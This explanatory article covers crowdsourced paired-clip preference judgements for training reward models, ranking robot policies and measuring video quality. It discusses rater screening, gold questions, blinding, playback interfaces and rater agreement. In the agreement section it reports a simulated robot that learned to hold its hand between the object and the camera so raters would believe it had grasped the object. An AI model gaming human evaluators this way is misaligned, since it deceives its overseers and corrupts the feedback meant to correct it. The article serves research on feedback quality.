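# Crowdsourced preference judgements on paired video clips: presentation, interface effects and rater agreement

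## What a paired-clip judgement is and what it is used for

A paired-clip judgement is one person's choice of which of two short videos is better. Researchers collect thousands of these judgements, often from people with no special training in what the videos show. Some use them to teach a robot or a game-playing program what people want from it. Others use them to rank video generators or to find out how much worse compression makes a video look to viewers.

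In one well-known version, the rater (the person who gives the judgement) sees two clips of a simulated one-legged robot named Hopper, each a second and a half long. The written guide tells raters to choose the clip in which the robot's centre, a particular joint, moves further to the right. If the two are roughly level on that, they choose the clip in which the centre is higher. The left arrow key picks the left clip and the right arrow key the right one. The up arrow means "tie", for clips that look about the same, and the down arrow means "can't tell", for clips the rater cannot follow. For example, if the left robot hops forward and the right one topples backwards, the rater presses the left arrow, and the next pair appears. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots on such answers, most of them from contractors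 who were new to the robots and the algorithm.

The key press then becomes an entry in a dataset, unless the rater chose "can't tell", which is not recorded. Each clip shows a segment, which is a stretch of observations and actions by the agent, the program that controls the robot. The entry holds the two segments and how the preference is divided between them. "Left" puts all the weight on the left segment, and "tie" gives each segment half. The entry doesn't include the rater's reasons or doubts, so an obvious choice is recorded the same way as one that was nearly a guess.

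### Three uses and their standards

Christiano and colleagues used the answers to train a reward model, a learned function that predicts which behaviour people prefer. The model gives each moment of behaviour a number, and training adjusts the numbers until the segments that raters chose tend to have the higher totals. The agent then learns from the model's scores, which can cover far more behaviour than a person could watch. Developers of video generators also build reward models. For *Through the PRISM* (2026), three professional annotators judged each pair of generated videos on visual quality, motion and how well each video matched the text prompt.

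The standard for a good answer (a "label", once it is in the dataset) depends on the task. The simulated robot tasks have a known reward, a formula for success that the researchers hide from the agent. The researchers can check a rater's answers against this formula, or compute the preferences from it without using raters, which gives synthetic labels. But people are most useful where nobody has a formula, and there the standard is whatever goal the researchers wrote down. In the Atari driving game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues normally asked raters to favour overtaking. For one experiment they wanted the car to stay level with the others, so the same clip of good overtaking would now be the worse one.

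A second use is ranking. In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared policies, the control programs that decide what a robot does. Raters watched two policies attempt the same task from the same starting position, then picked the better attempt or declared a tie. Their combined votes produced a ranking. *RoboArena* (2025) applies the same idea to real robots at several institutions. A few mistaken votes do little harm to a ranking as long as they don't favour one policy.

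Judgements of robot clips often depend on a fact, such as whether the carrot ended up on the plate, but judgements of generated video can depend more on taste. Raters for *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026) chose the clip that better carried out an editing instruction, which is still close to a question of fact. *VibeVideoBench* (2026) asked which video "better matches the prompt and is better overall", but a rater may find that one video matches the prompt better and the other is better overall. For *Parametric Trajectory Distillation for Few-Step Video Generation* (2026), people chose the set of clips they would rather watch, and an honest answer to that can hardly be mistaken. *TasteRoute* (2026) builds a separate preference profile for each annotator, so disagreement between annotators is part of what it is designed to learn.

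The third use is measuring the quality of processed video, such as video that has been through a codec (software that compresses and decompresses video). The aim is to measure how the video looks to viewers, so their judgements are themselves the benchmark. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, publishes formal standards for this field. Its *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023), usually known as P.910, includes pair comparison among its test methods. ITU approved a new edition in July 2026.

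According to Fora Soft, a video-software company, ITU's television standard BT.500 distinguishes expert observers, who know the flaws that the system under test can produce, from non-experts, who do not. An engineer who has spent years looking for blocky edges may notice damage that ordinary viewers would never see, which makes the engineer's judgement wrong for a study of ordinary viewers. Experts can be preferable for a dataset of restored videos, and *VQ-Jarvis* (2026) brought them in specifically to supply high-quality labels. Whether disagreement with experts counts against the crowd therefore depends on whose judgement the study needs.

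### Raters and safeguards

A crowd rater is someone researchers recruit through an online labour platform, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, where people do small tasks for small payments. An expert has specialist knowledge of what the clips show. Hired annotators often fall in between, since an employer can give them long guidelines and worked examples, as *Through the PRISM* did. A lack of expertise is not always a defect. Jangir and colleagues describe their Mechanical Turk raters as everyday end-users, the people robots are eventually supposed to serve.

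Crowdsourcing is difficult because researchers never meet the raters. ITU's *Subjective evaluation of media quality using a crowdsourcing approach* (2018) lists several possible problems: raters misread the instructions, do something else at the same time, use a poor screen, or try to earn the most money for the least effort. Naderi and Cutler (2025), in *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms*, add that some workers exploit the metadata in the video files. Researchers can ask a platform to admit only workers with a good record, but ITU warns that a good record on other jobs does not guarantee good work on the next one.

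Raters must therefore pass a qualification test before the real work begins. Jangir and colleagues used ten pairs of robot videos with obvious differences and admitted people who got at least eight right. Tests of processed video must also check that the rater can see properly. Naderi and Cutler (2022), in *A crowdsourcing approach to video quality assessment*, had people read two colour-vision plates and find the gaps in small broken rings. They also used pairs of sharp and blurred pictures to check whether someone was sitting too close to the screen or too far away.

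Raters who pass screening can still stop paying attention later, so researchers mix in gold questions, which are pairs whose answers they already know. The ITU advises that raters should not be able to recognise a gold question without doing the task properly, and that faking an answer should take as much effort as giving an honest one.

ITU treats "gold standard question" and "trapping question" as the same thing, but Naderi and Cutler separate them in their 2022 tool. Their gold clip has a quality that the experimenter knows to be excellent or bad. Their trapping clip contains a message in the middle of the video telling the viewer which score to select, so any attentive viewer who can read will get it right, even one who is poor at judging video quality. Gold questions are also easy, because they need answers that no reasonable person would dispute. A perfect record on them is therefore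 good evidence that a rater is paying attention and has a basic understanding of the task, but weak evidence that the rater can judge small differences in quality, which may make up most of the work.

Two further safeguards deal with bias in honest raters. One is blinding, which means that the rater does not know which system made which clip. *WorldJen* (2026), a comparison of video generators, labels the clips only "Video A" and "Video B", and *LiveSVG* (2026) keeps the names of the animation methods in fields hidden from raters. Without blinding, a vote could reflect a brand's reputation or a wish to please researchers testing their own method.

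Randomised left-right placement means choosing at random, separately for each pair, which clip goes on the left. If a tired rater tends to pick the left-hand clip, a system that is always on the left gets those careless votes and appears better than it is. With random placement, the careless votes fall about equally on both systems, so they add noise to the result but don't bias it towards either one.

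### Why compare instead of score

The obvious alternative is an absolute rating, a score for one clip on a fixed scale, such as the five steps from "bad" to "excellent" that are common in video-quality tests. But people interpret these scales differently. The same clip may be "good" to one rater and "fair" to another, and someone who has just watched ten bad clips may rate the eleventh generously. A comparison avoids much of this problem, because a strict rater and a lenient one can both say that the left robot did better without agreeing on what counts as a good performance. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to be consistent that way.

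Judging a performance takes less skill than giving one, so people can compare clips of tasks they could not demonstrate. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019), a survey of ways to teach agents, points out that some tasks are too hard for people to demonstrate. For example, nobody can easily steer a many-jointed robot with an unfamiliar body through a run, but most people can see which of two robots is running better.

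Comparisons also have drawbacks. An answer shows which clip the rater prefers but not by how much. *WorldJen* recovers some of this information by also asking raters whether the winner is slightly, clearly or much better. The number of pairs grows quickly as generators are added: with six generators, each prompt needs six ratings but fifteen comparisons to cover every pair. The preferred clip may also still be bad, which is presumably why *VibeVideoBench* offers "both bad" as an answer.

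Two videos usually differ in several ways at once. If one has the sharper picture and the other the more natural movement, the rater has to decide how much each counts, and the vote doesn't record that decision. *IsoVRBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial pairs that differ in a single property. Difficulties like these may help explain why, in *SoliReward* (2025), annotators agreed with one another more when they gave a yes-or-no verdict on a single generated video than when they chose between two.

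### Agreement, consistency and validity

A "reliable" set of labels can mean different things, and the procedure in *VQ-Jarvis* illustrates two of them. Volunteers watch two restored versions of a video side by side and answer A, B or tie. Three volunteers judge each pair independently, and inter-rater agreement is the extent to which they give the same answer. Volunteers see some pairs again at a later stage, and test-retest consistency is the extent to which each volunteer repeats their earlier answer.

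Neither of these shows whether the volunteers picked the better restoration. That is a question of validity, or whether the answers measure what the study is meant to measure. Checking validity requires a reference from outside the group of raters, such as a known reward or an expert's answers to the same pairs. The experts in *VQ-Jarvis* labelled 2,000 additional pairs, so their labels add to the dataset but don't test the volunteers' answers.

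Consistency, agreement and validity can mostly occur without one another. A rater who always presses "left" is perfectly consistent if a repeated pair comes back with the clips in the same places, but the answers tell the researcher nothing about the clips. Swapping the sides on the repeat reveals the problem. Two people with settled but opposite tastes are each consistent and never agree, yet both give valid answers if the study is about personal taste. Some agreement is luck. Two people pressing one of two keys at random will match about half the time, so researchers often report chance-corrected agreement. Poor consistency does lower agreement, because a rater whose answers change at random from one day to the next can match other raters only by luck.

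High agreement between raters does not guarantee that their judgements are valid. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to hold its empty hand between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping the object. If three careful raters compared that clip with one in which the hand reaches for the object and narrowly misses, all three would choose the false grasp, and they would choose it again a week later. Their agreement and consistency would be perfect, but the reward model would learn to reward blocking the camera. Adding more raters would only make the error look more certain, and a gold question would catch it only if the researchers already knew about the trick. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

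Sometimes the clip doesn't show what raters would need to see, and no change to the raters would help. The standard versions of the simulated robot tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. The segment includes torque but the clip doesn't show it, so a rater could easily prefer a robot that was straining its motors. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty from the reward because raters could not have seen the torques.

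## How clips of agent behaviour are made and labelled

Raters see a short clip of an agent's run, which a program has cut out, rendered from one camera position and set beside another clip. They then answer a prewritten question about the pair. The pipeline's designer makes a choice at each of these steps, and most of these choices can change which clip raters prefer.

Three pipelines are documented well enough to follow from the agent's run to the stored label. Christiano and colleagues built theirs to train simulated robots and Atari players. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) presents a general platform for collecting human feedback on agents. The organisers of MineRL BASALT, a competition for agents that play Minecraft, used raters to decide which team won.

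### From a run to a pair of clips

The 2017 system has three parts that run at the same time. In the first, the agent acts in its simulated world, producing long recordings of what it observed and did. The second cuts segments from the recordings, pairs them and sends some of the pairs to a person. The third fits the reward model to all the answers so far, and the agent then learns to score higher under the updated model. None of the parts waits for the others, so the behaviour that raters judge keeps changing while they work.

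A robot clip lasts 1.5 seconds and covers 15 to 60 simulator time steps, depending on the robot. An Atari clip has 25 steps and lasts 1.7 seconds at 15 frames per second. Christiano and colleagues chose such short clips after watching how long people took to judge them. The Atari agent makes one decision every four game frames, so a clip at 15 frames per second is presumably choppier than what a person sees when playing.

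The system chooses which pairs of clips to show raters by using three reward models, each trained on a slightly different resampling of the raters' answers. For every pair that a rater will see, it draws about ten candidates, computes each model's prediction, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions differ most. For example, a pair is a strong candidate if the three models put the chance that a rater will prefer the left clip at 90, 50 and 10 percent. If all three put it at 50 percent, the pair may be a toss-up, but the system skips it because the predictions agree.

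Raters therefore get pairs that are hard for the models to judge. Many of these pairs may also be hard for people, in which case raters would agree less often than on pairs drawn at random. It is also unclear whether selecting pairs this way is worth the effort. Christiano and colleagues call their method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it made the agent's performance worse.

A quarter of the robot comparisons and the first 500 Atari comparisons show an agent that has not learned anything yet, so contractors begin by comparing clips of random movement. The system then asks for comparisons less often, at about half the rate once the agent has acted for about twice as long. For Atari, the reward model trains on only the latest 3,000 answers, so judgements of the earliest behaviour eventually drop out.

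Contractors followed this schedule only roughly, and one person's departure from it made progress on Hopper irregular. Christiano and colleagues also suspect that uneven work left some Atari labels concentrated in a narrow range of situations, because labels given in a burst all cover whatever the agent is doing at the time.

Contractors signed up for a slot in a shared spreadsheet, then opened a web page that showed them one pair of clips after another. Occasionally the server ran out of clips, so they waited a minute and refreshed the page. If that didn't help, they messaged a member of the team on Slack, an option anonymous crowd raters rarely have. The average answer took 3 to 5 seconds, so the 700 comparisons for one robot took less than an hour.

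The paper does not give the picture size, the video format or how the clips played, for example whether they looped. These details matter to anyone repeating the work. Four seconds is enough to watch two 1.5-second clips carefully once each, or about twice each if they play together and loop.

### Rules for choosing the better clip

The Hopper guide ranks clips by distance first and uses height to break ties. Seven other robots have similar guides. The same two rules apply to Walker, which has two legs. Swimmer and Cheetah only have to move right as fast as possible. Ant should first stand upright or, failing that, keep its centre as high as it can. Its speed to the right matters only when both robots being compared are upright or neither is.

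The guide for Reacher, an arm that should hold a green dot close to a red one, ranks an arm that stays at a middling distance throughout the clip above one that is near the target for part of it and far away for the rest. Because the reward model adds up scores for each moment, it can learn this preference only if its penalty grows faster than the distance does. If the penalty equalled the distance, an arm that spent half the clip at zero and half at two units would tie with an arm that stayed at one. The double pendulum has a similar rule about height.

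For every robot and game, raters were instructed to choose the clip in which better things happen and to judge only what the clip shows. Atari contractors were also told to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, so an agent gets no credit for having more lives left or having reached a later level. This suits the reward model, which has to learn the value of what happens in each two-second clip, since the agent's earlier behaviour belongs to other segments.

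Contractors had to play each game for five minutes before labelling it, because a short clip often doesn't show what a game is about. The guides also indicate roughly how much each event should count. In BeamRider, shooting an enemy ship is "good" and getting shot is "very bad", so contractors should presumably prefer a clip in which little happens to one that contains one of each.

"Can't tell" answers remove some kinds of comparison more than others. The pendulum guide tells contractors to expect many such answers because the pendulum is often off the side of the screen, so the reward model gets few labels for those positions. A special rule reduces this loss by having contractors prefer a visible pendulum that is still up to one they can't see. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to use "can't tell" only when they were truly confused.

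### A platform for many tasks

Christiano and colleagues built their pipeline for one project, whereas Yuan and colleagues designed theirs for other researchers to reuse and labelled 30 tasks with it, from walking robots to simulated driving. Raters work in a web browser, and a central server chooses what to show them and collects their answers. To add a new set of recordings, a researcher writes three functions: one to load the data, one to sample segments from it, and one to turn a segment into something a person can watch. The server converts each answer to a standard format and puts it in shared storage, such as an SQL database, so that many people can label at once.

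Most of the labels are for recordings that already existed. The platform can choose pairs at random or pick those on which reward models disagree, as Christiano and colleagues did. If an agent is still learning, the platform can favour its recent behaviour, so that raters don't spend time on mistakes it has stopped making. Researchers can also write their own selection rule.

About 100 paid workers did the labelling. They were aged 18 to 45, came from many professions and had no research experience in robotics or reinforcement learning (training an agent by reward). Each got a description of the task, rules for judging and five worked examples in which the researchers explained their own answers. The researchers also included gold questions, which experts had already answered, and discarded work that fell below a set accuracy on them. A later section describes how they tested the examples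 and this filter. The researchers improved the task description when they noticed recurring mistakes, so people who worked before and after a change may have answered slightly different questions.

Raters can answer left, right or equal. There is no "can't tell" option, so a rater who cannot decide may choose "equal", and that answer then counts as evidence that the two clips are equally good. Christiano and colleagues would have deleted such an answer. Deletion loses the hard cases, while the "equal" label misdescribes some of them. Offering both "equal" and "can't tell" would let researchers distinguish indifference from confusion.

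The judging rules also differ, even for the same robot. Suppose one Walker lurches a long way to the right and is about to fall, while the other walks steadily but covers less ground. Christiano and colleagues told raters to put distance first, so the lurching robot wins. Yuan and colleagues told them to prefer a robot that walks normally to one that is about to fall, however far the falling robot gets. Both labels are correct under their own instructions. Merging the two datasets would therefore train a reward model on contradictory labels, and checks on raters' attention would not detect the problem.

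Some of the rules require finer judgements than a viewer can probably make. On a straight road, raters first check which car reached the endpoint and whether either crashed or left the road. If that doesn't decide the comparison, they judge by average speed when the cars differ by more than 3 metres per second, and otherwise by the time each car spends in the correct lane. If the cars keep to their lanes equally well, raters may choose "equal" when the speeds differ by less than 0.2 metres per second, but no rule covers a difference of, say, 1 metre per second.

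These clips are 50 steps long, and each step is a tenth of a second of driving, so each clip covers five seconds on the road. Over five seconds, a speed difference of 0.2 metres per second adds up to one metre, which a rater would have to notice across two separate videos. Yuan and colleagues list a frame rate of 15 frames per second. If every step supplies one frame, the clip lasts about 3.3 seconds and the cars appear to drive one and a half times their real speed. Both clips in a pair speed up equally, so the faster car still looks faster, but nobody could judge its speed in metres per second by eye.

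For one simulated walker, Yuan and colleagues had raters compare the clips separately on speed, stride, torso height, which leg the robot favours and how human it looks. The dataset therefore records which clip won on each quality, but each pair requires five answers.

### Long videos and a contest

The Minecraft contest has much longer videos and uses raters' answers for a different purpose, to rank the finished agents. *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) sets out four tasks that are hard to capture in a reward formula: find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, pen up a pair of farm animals, and build a house that matches the others in a village. The time limits in the 2022 contest ran from 3 minutes for the cave to 12 for the house.

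According to the plan, raters would first see examples of better and worse attempts, to calibrate their judgement. They would then watch two agents attempt the same task in the same Minecraft world and choose the one that did it better. The organisers would pick the matches they expected to be most informative about the ranking. Because a losing team can't learn what went wrong from a vote alone, raters would also answer questions about particular features of the attempt.

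The organisers also wanted a public leaderboard during the contest, and hoped to fill it with little effort by having teams judge each other's agents for an hour or two whenever they submitted new ones. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the leaderboard had too few answers to be reliable and that the final ranking was completely different. The final ranking took thousands of comparisons, and the acknowledgements name eight people who supplied them. Even then, the top three teams were so close that a second round of judging might have put them in another order.

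For the next contest, the organisers moved to Amazon Mechanical Turk (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*). They admitted only workers with more than 10,000 accepted tasks and an acceptance rate above 99 percent. Applicants then took a multiple-choice quiz on Minecraft and had to get at least 65 percent of the tick-boxes right. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the quiz in full. Its questions cover, for example, which creatures can hurt a player and which items a player can eat. Ticking boxes at random would get about half of them right, so the quiz probably turned away people who had never played the game but few others.

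Each time a rater accepted a job, the website picked one of the four tasks at random. It then chose two videos with the same seed, the number from which Minecraft generates its world, so that both agents started in the same place with the same surroundings. It selected the agents to reduce the uncertainty in TrueSkill, a rating system for games that the organisers used to rank them. The page called the agents only "Left Player" and "Right Player".

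Raters filled in a form below the videos. Some questions were factual, such as whether each player had entered a cave. Others were comparative, such as which player moved more efficiently or seemed more human, and allowed "draw" and "N/A" as answers. Finally, raters chose the better player overall, or "draw", and explained their choice in at least 100 characters. The stored record contains the names of the two agents, the videos, the answers and the explanation.

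The reasons helped with quality control. The organisers checked them for duplicated or irrelevant text and removed 417 answers, which left 3,049 from 65 workers. About one answer in eight was unusable, even though everyone had an almost perfect record on the platform and had passed the quiz. Checking the reasons can expose a rater who pasted the same sentence into every form. It is less likely to expose someone who watched carefully but misjudged the result, and a rater who didn't watch at all can now use a language model to write a plausible reason.

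The reasons also show what a vote can be based on. In one waterfall match, the rater preferred the player on the right, who had not finished the task but could at least find the way around, while the other "couldn't even manage to climb the side of a mountain". The vote was meant to pick the better waterfall-maker, but the rater based it on how well the players got around. An analyst who had only the vote could not know this.

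All of this made the answers slow and expensive to collect. The organisers paid $3.75 per answer, expecting each to take 15 minutes, but the average was about five, which raised the effective pay from $15 to nearly $44 an hour. The whole collection cost $14,849, or almost $5 for each valid answer. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 of their labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent each. However, each of those labels took a single key press, while a Minecraft rater had to fill in a whole form.

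It is also unclear how closely raters watched. They spent a little over six minutes on an average pair of house-building videos, but an agent that used its full 12 minutes would have produced a video about twice that long. Many agents may have stopped early, or raters may have skipped ahead.

### Draws and the busiest raters

Raters called a draw in 28 percent of the cave matches, 31 percent of the waterfall matches, and 44 percent of the matches in each of the animal pen and house tasks. Milani and colleagues conclude that the agents were harder to tell apart on those last two tasks, and they collected extra answers for them to make the ranking more stable. A draw can mean that both agents did the task or that neither did. The best agent scored far below the human players the organisers had included, so it was probably common that neither agent had succeeded.

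In 2021 the draw rate was 80 percent. The agents had improved by 2022, which would make them easier to tell apart, but the organisers had also changed their raters, and Milani and colleagues acknowledge that the change of raters may explain the drop. Requiring a written reason may also have reduced draws, since a rater who must explain an answer has more cause to look for a difference. Draw rates also depend on which agents the website pairs up. A system that selects informative matches tends to avoid contests with an obvious winner, so random pairs of the same agents might produce fewer draws.

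The 65 workers gave an average of 47 answers each, but the amount varied widely. About ten people gave more than 100 each, together making up at least a third of the dataset, and the busiest gave roughly 300, about a tenth of the total. Milani and colleagues consider this a healthy diversity. It is certainly better than in 2021, and no single person could have decided the ranking.

But the dataset contains fewer independent opinions than 65 raters or 3,049 answers would suggest. If the busiest rater calls a draw whenever both agents fail, while others choose the agent that failed less badly, that one habit affects up to a tenth of the answers. Collecting more answers from the same person won't average it out. The effect on the ranking may be small, because a habit of this kind doesn't favour any particular team. Such habits matter more when the answers are used to train a reward model, since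 the model may learn ten people's idea of a good Minecraft house.

Any crowd study that lets people take as many jobs as they like will probably have this problem to some degree. Capping the number of answers per person would reduce it, but researchers would have to recruit and screen more people. They can also leave out the busiest raters one at a time and see whether the result changes.

### What the picture hides and what it gives away

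Raters can judge only what is on the screen. Yuan and colleagues tell them that Walker, Hopper and Cheetah should travel as far as possible using as little energy as possible, but energy use is about as hard to see as the torques that Christiano and colleagues left out of the reward. Their more detailed rules mention only distance, posture and stability, so raters have to guess energy use from how violently the robot moves, or ignore it. If they ignore it, the labels reflect a different goal from the one in the instructions.

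In Minecraft, the videos show only what the player is looking at. An agent could build a good house and never turn round to show it, or damage the village just outside the picture. The organisers partly addressed this in the tasks. After building the house, the agent has to turn slowly so that the walls and roof are visible, and the waterfall task ends with the agent looking at the waterfall. This helps the rater, but it also means that an agent that builds well will lose votes if it shows its work badly.

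Atari games display the score, so a reward model could learn to read it and ignore the play. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues covered the score with a black area in all seven games, and also hid the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. The paper doesn't state whether the contractors saw the same black areas. If they did, they also had to judge the play rather than read the score. Yuan and colleagues tell raters of Breakout, Enduro and Qbert that the clip with more scoring is better, which is easier to judge when the score is visible than when raters have to count hits and passes.

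The reward model's input may also differ from what the rater sees. In the Atari experiments, the model takes in four small greyscale frames, but the contractors evidently saw colour, because their guide to Pong distinguishes an orange paddle from a green one. Conversely, the human demonstrations that accompany the Minecraft contest come from different computers, which compressed the video in slightly different ways. Milani and colleagues note that people can't see the difference but a learning algorithm might detect it.

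Clips cut automatically from a long run often begin or end in awkward places. In some Atari clips, the agent is already dead at the start. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to treat such a clip as average play, because the death happened earlier, but to treat a clip as definitely bad if it showed the agent dying or might contain even one frame of the death. One frame lasts about 0.07 seconds, so a slightly different cut can turn a bad clip into an average one. The rule at least helps different contractors judge the same clip the same way.

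Raters also need a rule for clips of robots that have fallen over. In the standard versions of several robot tasks, the run ends when the robot falls, which gives the agent a hint that falling is bad. Christiano and colleagues removed these endings so that the hints would come from people. As a result, a clip may show a robot lying on the ground for the full second and a half.

The two clips in a pair also usually start from different situations. One robot may already be running while the other is still getting up. Christiano and colleagues could not restart the simulator from a state of their choosing, so they relied on the instruction to judge only what happens in the clip. The Minecraft organisers could use the same seed for both agents, which removes most of the problem, though the two videos diverge as soon as the agents make different choices.

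Yuan and colleagues often do the opposite and have raters take the agent's situation into account. In their hammer task, a clip in which the nail is already fully in the wood beats one in which the robot is still driving it in. In their maze task, when both ants are walking normally, the one nearer the end wins, even if it is ahead because of where the program cut the clips. A reward model trained on such answers will give high reward for being at the goal, while the Atari instructions favour what the agent does during the clip. Either can be reasonable to teach. If the instructions don't specify which to judge, some raters will credit the finished nail and others the hammering, and their disagreement will look like carelessness.

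The table compares the main choices, using the 2022 contest for BASALT.

| | Christiano and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Milani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the answers | Training a reward model during the agent's learning | Training reward models, mostly on existing recordings | Ranking finished agents |
| Length of clip | 1.5 s (robots), 1.7 s (Atari) | About 2 to 4 s | Up to 3 to 12 minutes, depending on the task |
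| Choice of pairs | Disagreement among three reward models | Random, disagreement, recent behaviour or a custom rule | Same seed, agents chosen to reduce uncertainty in the ranking |
| Raters | Contractors, sometimes the researchers | About 100 paid workers | 65 Mechanical Turk workers |
| Preparation | Short guide; 5 minutes of play for Atari | Detailed rules, five worked examples; 10 minutes of play for Atari | Minecraft quiz, example videos |
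| Answers offered | Left, right, tie, can't tell | Left, right, equal | Left, right, draw, plus detailed questions and a written reason |
| If the rater can't decide | Comparison deleted | Stored as equal | Stored as a draw |
| Number of answers | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game | 2,000 per task | 3,049 over four tasks |

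## How generated and processed videos are shown to raters

Clips from a single simulator usually share a picture size and frame rate, but generated videos often don't. One generator may produce a wide, silent five-second clip and another a square eight-second clip with music. Researchers therefore have to decide how to fit both clips on one web page, how to play them, and how much of them a rater must watch.

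Most of what is known about these decisions comes from the appendices of papers and the help pages of crowdsourcing platforms. These sources describe what designers built and often why, but not whether a feature improved the labels. To test that, researchers would have to collect votes on the same pairs with and without the feature. *WorldJen* describes its voting page in unusual detail and reports six experiments on its method, but the voting page stayed the same in all six, which concern the AI judge that the paper compares with its human raters.

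### Size, length and sound

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models*, compared five generators and showed every clip at the same height. They did no other processing because they thought it would be unfair to some generators. Converting all clips to one frame rate removes the smoother motion of a generator that produces more frames per second. Cropping can remove something the prompt asked for, and raters may then mark the video down for leaving it out. They accept that some comparisons need more processing but argue, without having tested it, that scaling alone is the fairer general rule. In the earlier papers they surveyed, most researchers also either scaled the videos or left them unchanged.

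Clips shown at the same height can still differ in area. One of the five generators produced clips of 512 by 320 pixels, which cover 60 percent more area than a square clip of the same height, and a rater might find the bigger picture more impressive. The display size also partly determines how much resolution counts in the vote, because a small display hides the fine detail of a high-resolution clip and a large one exposes the blur in a low-resolution clip.

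Two compressed versions of the same source video usually match in shape and length, so studies of processed video avoid some of these problems. But resizing is riskier in these studies, because it can blur away the compression damage that raters are supposed to look for.

Differences in length are harder to fix. In *WorldJen*, Veo 3.1 Fast made clips of about eight seconds, and the other five generators made clips of about five. The researchers decided against cutting Veo's clips to five seconds because the last three seconds might contain the end of the requested action. They couldn't request eight-second clips from every generator because some didn't offer them. The extra time may help Veo by giving it longer to carry out a complicated instruction, or hurt it by giving a face or background longer to change by mistake. *WorldJen* calls this an open problem for the whole field.

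Some of the clips in *WorldJen* also had sound, which the study did not evaluate. The instructions didn't mention sound, so raters had no guidance on whether to count music that played with only one clip of a pair. In *AVGen-Bench*, Zhou, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested generators that produce pictures and sound together, and raters sometimes had to judge speech. Two talking clips are hard to follow if they play at once, so simultaneous playback suits silent clips much better.

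### Hiding which system made a clip

*WorldJen* and Zhou and colleagues both hide the generators' names and choose at random which clip goes on the left. *WorldJen* also doesn't tell raters how many generators there are. But its raters could still identify Veo by clip length, because every eight-second clip came from Veo. Each generator appeared in a third of the pairs, so the three people who judged all 750 pairs saw one noticeably longer clip in 250 of them. One of the three was a co-author of the paper.

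The paper's claim that the masking made it "infeasible to preferentially score a specific model" seems too strong. The blinding could not have prevented raters from recognising the longer clip and voting for it for that reason. There is no evidence that anyone did so, and Veo may well have deserved its first place in the human ranking.

This was less of a problem in *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates programs that rewrite a short request as detailed instructions for a video generator. Researchers can compare two enhancers by giving the instructions from each to the same generator, so the usual length, sound and visual quirks of its clips don't reveal which enhancer was used. A rater might still learn to recognise an enhancer that usually splits a scene into several shots.

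Watermarks can also identify a generator. Zhang and colleagues report that some studies add watermarks to make videos from different generators look more alike, presumably so that a company's own mark doesn't stand out. They object that the added marks can make it harder to judge how well a video matches its prompt.

Even with random placement, careless votes for the left-hand clip remain in the data as noise. Shao and colleagues therefore tested each of their 60 trained experts for a preference for one side, and discarded everything submitted by those who showed a significant one. This removes some noise but also some good data, because at the usual 5 percent significance level, about three of 60 unbiased experts would fail the test by chance.

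Researchers can check whether raters favour the left-hand clip only if they record which side each clip was on. For each vote, *WorldJen* stores the names of the two generators, the winner, the loser and the strength of the preference, but it has no separate column for the side. Anyone reusing the data could run this check only if the two names happen to be listed in the order the clips appeared on screen.

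### Loading and playing the clips

A slow internet connection can make a good video look bad. Raters often judge how smooth the motion is, and if a clip stalls for half a second, they may be unable to tell whether the connection or the generator caused it.

While a rater watches one pair in *WorldJen*, the browser fetches the next two. The clips in a pair start together once both have fully loaded. If a clip is still loading after five seconds, a message appears, and after twelve seconds the page fetches a fresh copy.

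The clips then loop until the rater votes. The space bar pauses or resumes both, and the R key restarts both. Looping works well for clips of the same length, because the rater always sees the same moment of each. But if each clip loops on its own, a five-second clip starts again while an eight-second clip still has three seconds left. The rater is then comparing the start of one video with a later part of the other, unless they press R.

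Shao and colleagues let their experts play the two videos together, play either one separately, or replay them. Playing them together makes it easier to compare timing. For example, if the request is for a boy who cheers up when his brother hugs him, the rater can see in which video the boy smiles too early. But nobody can watch two faces closely at once, so small faults are probably easier to find when one video plays at a time.

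Raters who control playback don't all watch a pair in the same way. One expert may watch both videos together once, while another replays each three times. If they disagree, the cause may be their taste or their viewing habits, and researchers can separate the two only if the page records how each person watched.

Researchers can build a rating page on a crowdsourcing platform from ready-made parts. Toloka's *Comparing video clips*, a help page last updated in August 2023, explains how to place two videos side by side and start both with one play button or keyboard shortcut. Otherwise, the worker has to start each video separately, and the second lags slightly behind the first. A shared button starts the videos together but doesn't by itself keep them synchronized if one stalls.

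Toloka suggests a vertical list for videos that workers don't need to watch at the same time, with the answer buttons in a sidebar so that they stay in view. On a small screen, a worker may then see only one video at a time and have to compare it with a memory of the other. If a paper described its method only as "pairwise comparison on Toloka", readers would not know whether workers could see both videos at once or had to compare them from memory.

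### Locking the vote

Raters who are paid per answer earn more by answering quickly, so some pages disable voting until the clips have played. In *WorldJen*, the voting buttons stay locked until ten seconds after both clips start playing, and a progress bar under each video shows the wait. Ten seconds is long enough to play a clip of either length in full.

The lock slows raters down. Anyone who judged all 750 pairs spent at least two hours and five minutes waiting for buttons to unlock, and a screen suggested a break after every 50 pairs. A ten-second lock would have at least doubled the average time per answer for the contractors who compared robot clips for Christiano and colleagues. That delay may be acceptable in a study with 2,696 votes, but it is a serious problem for a reward model that needs new labels while the agent is learning.

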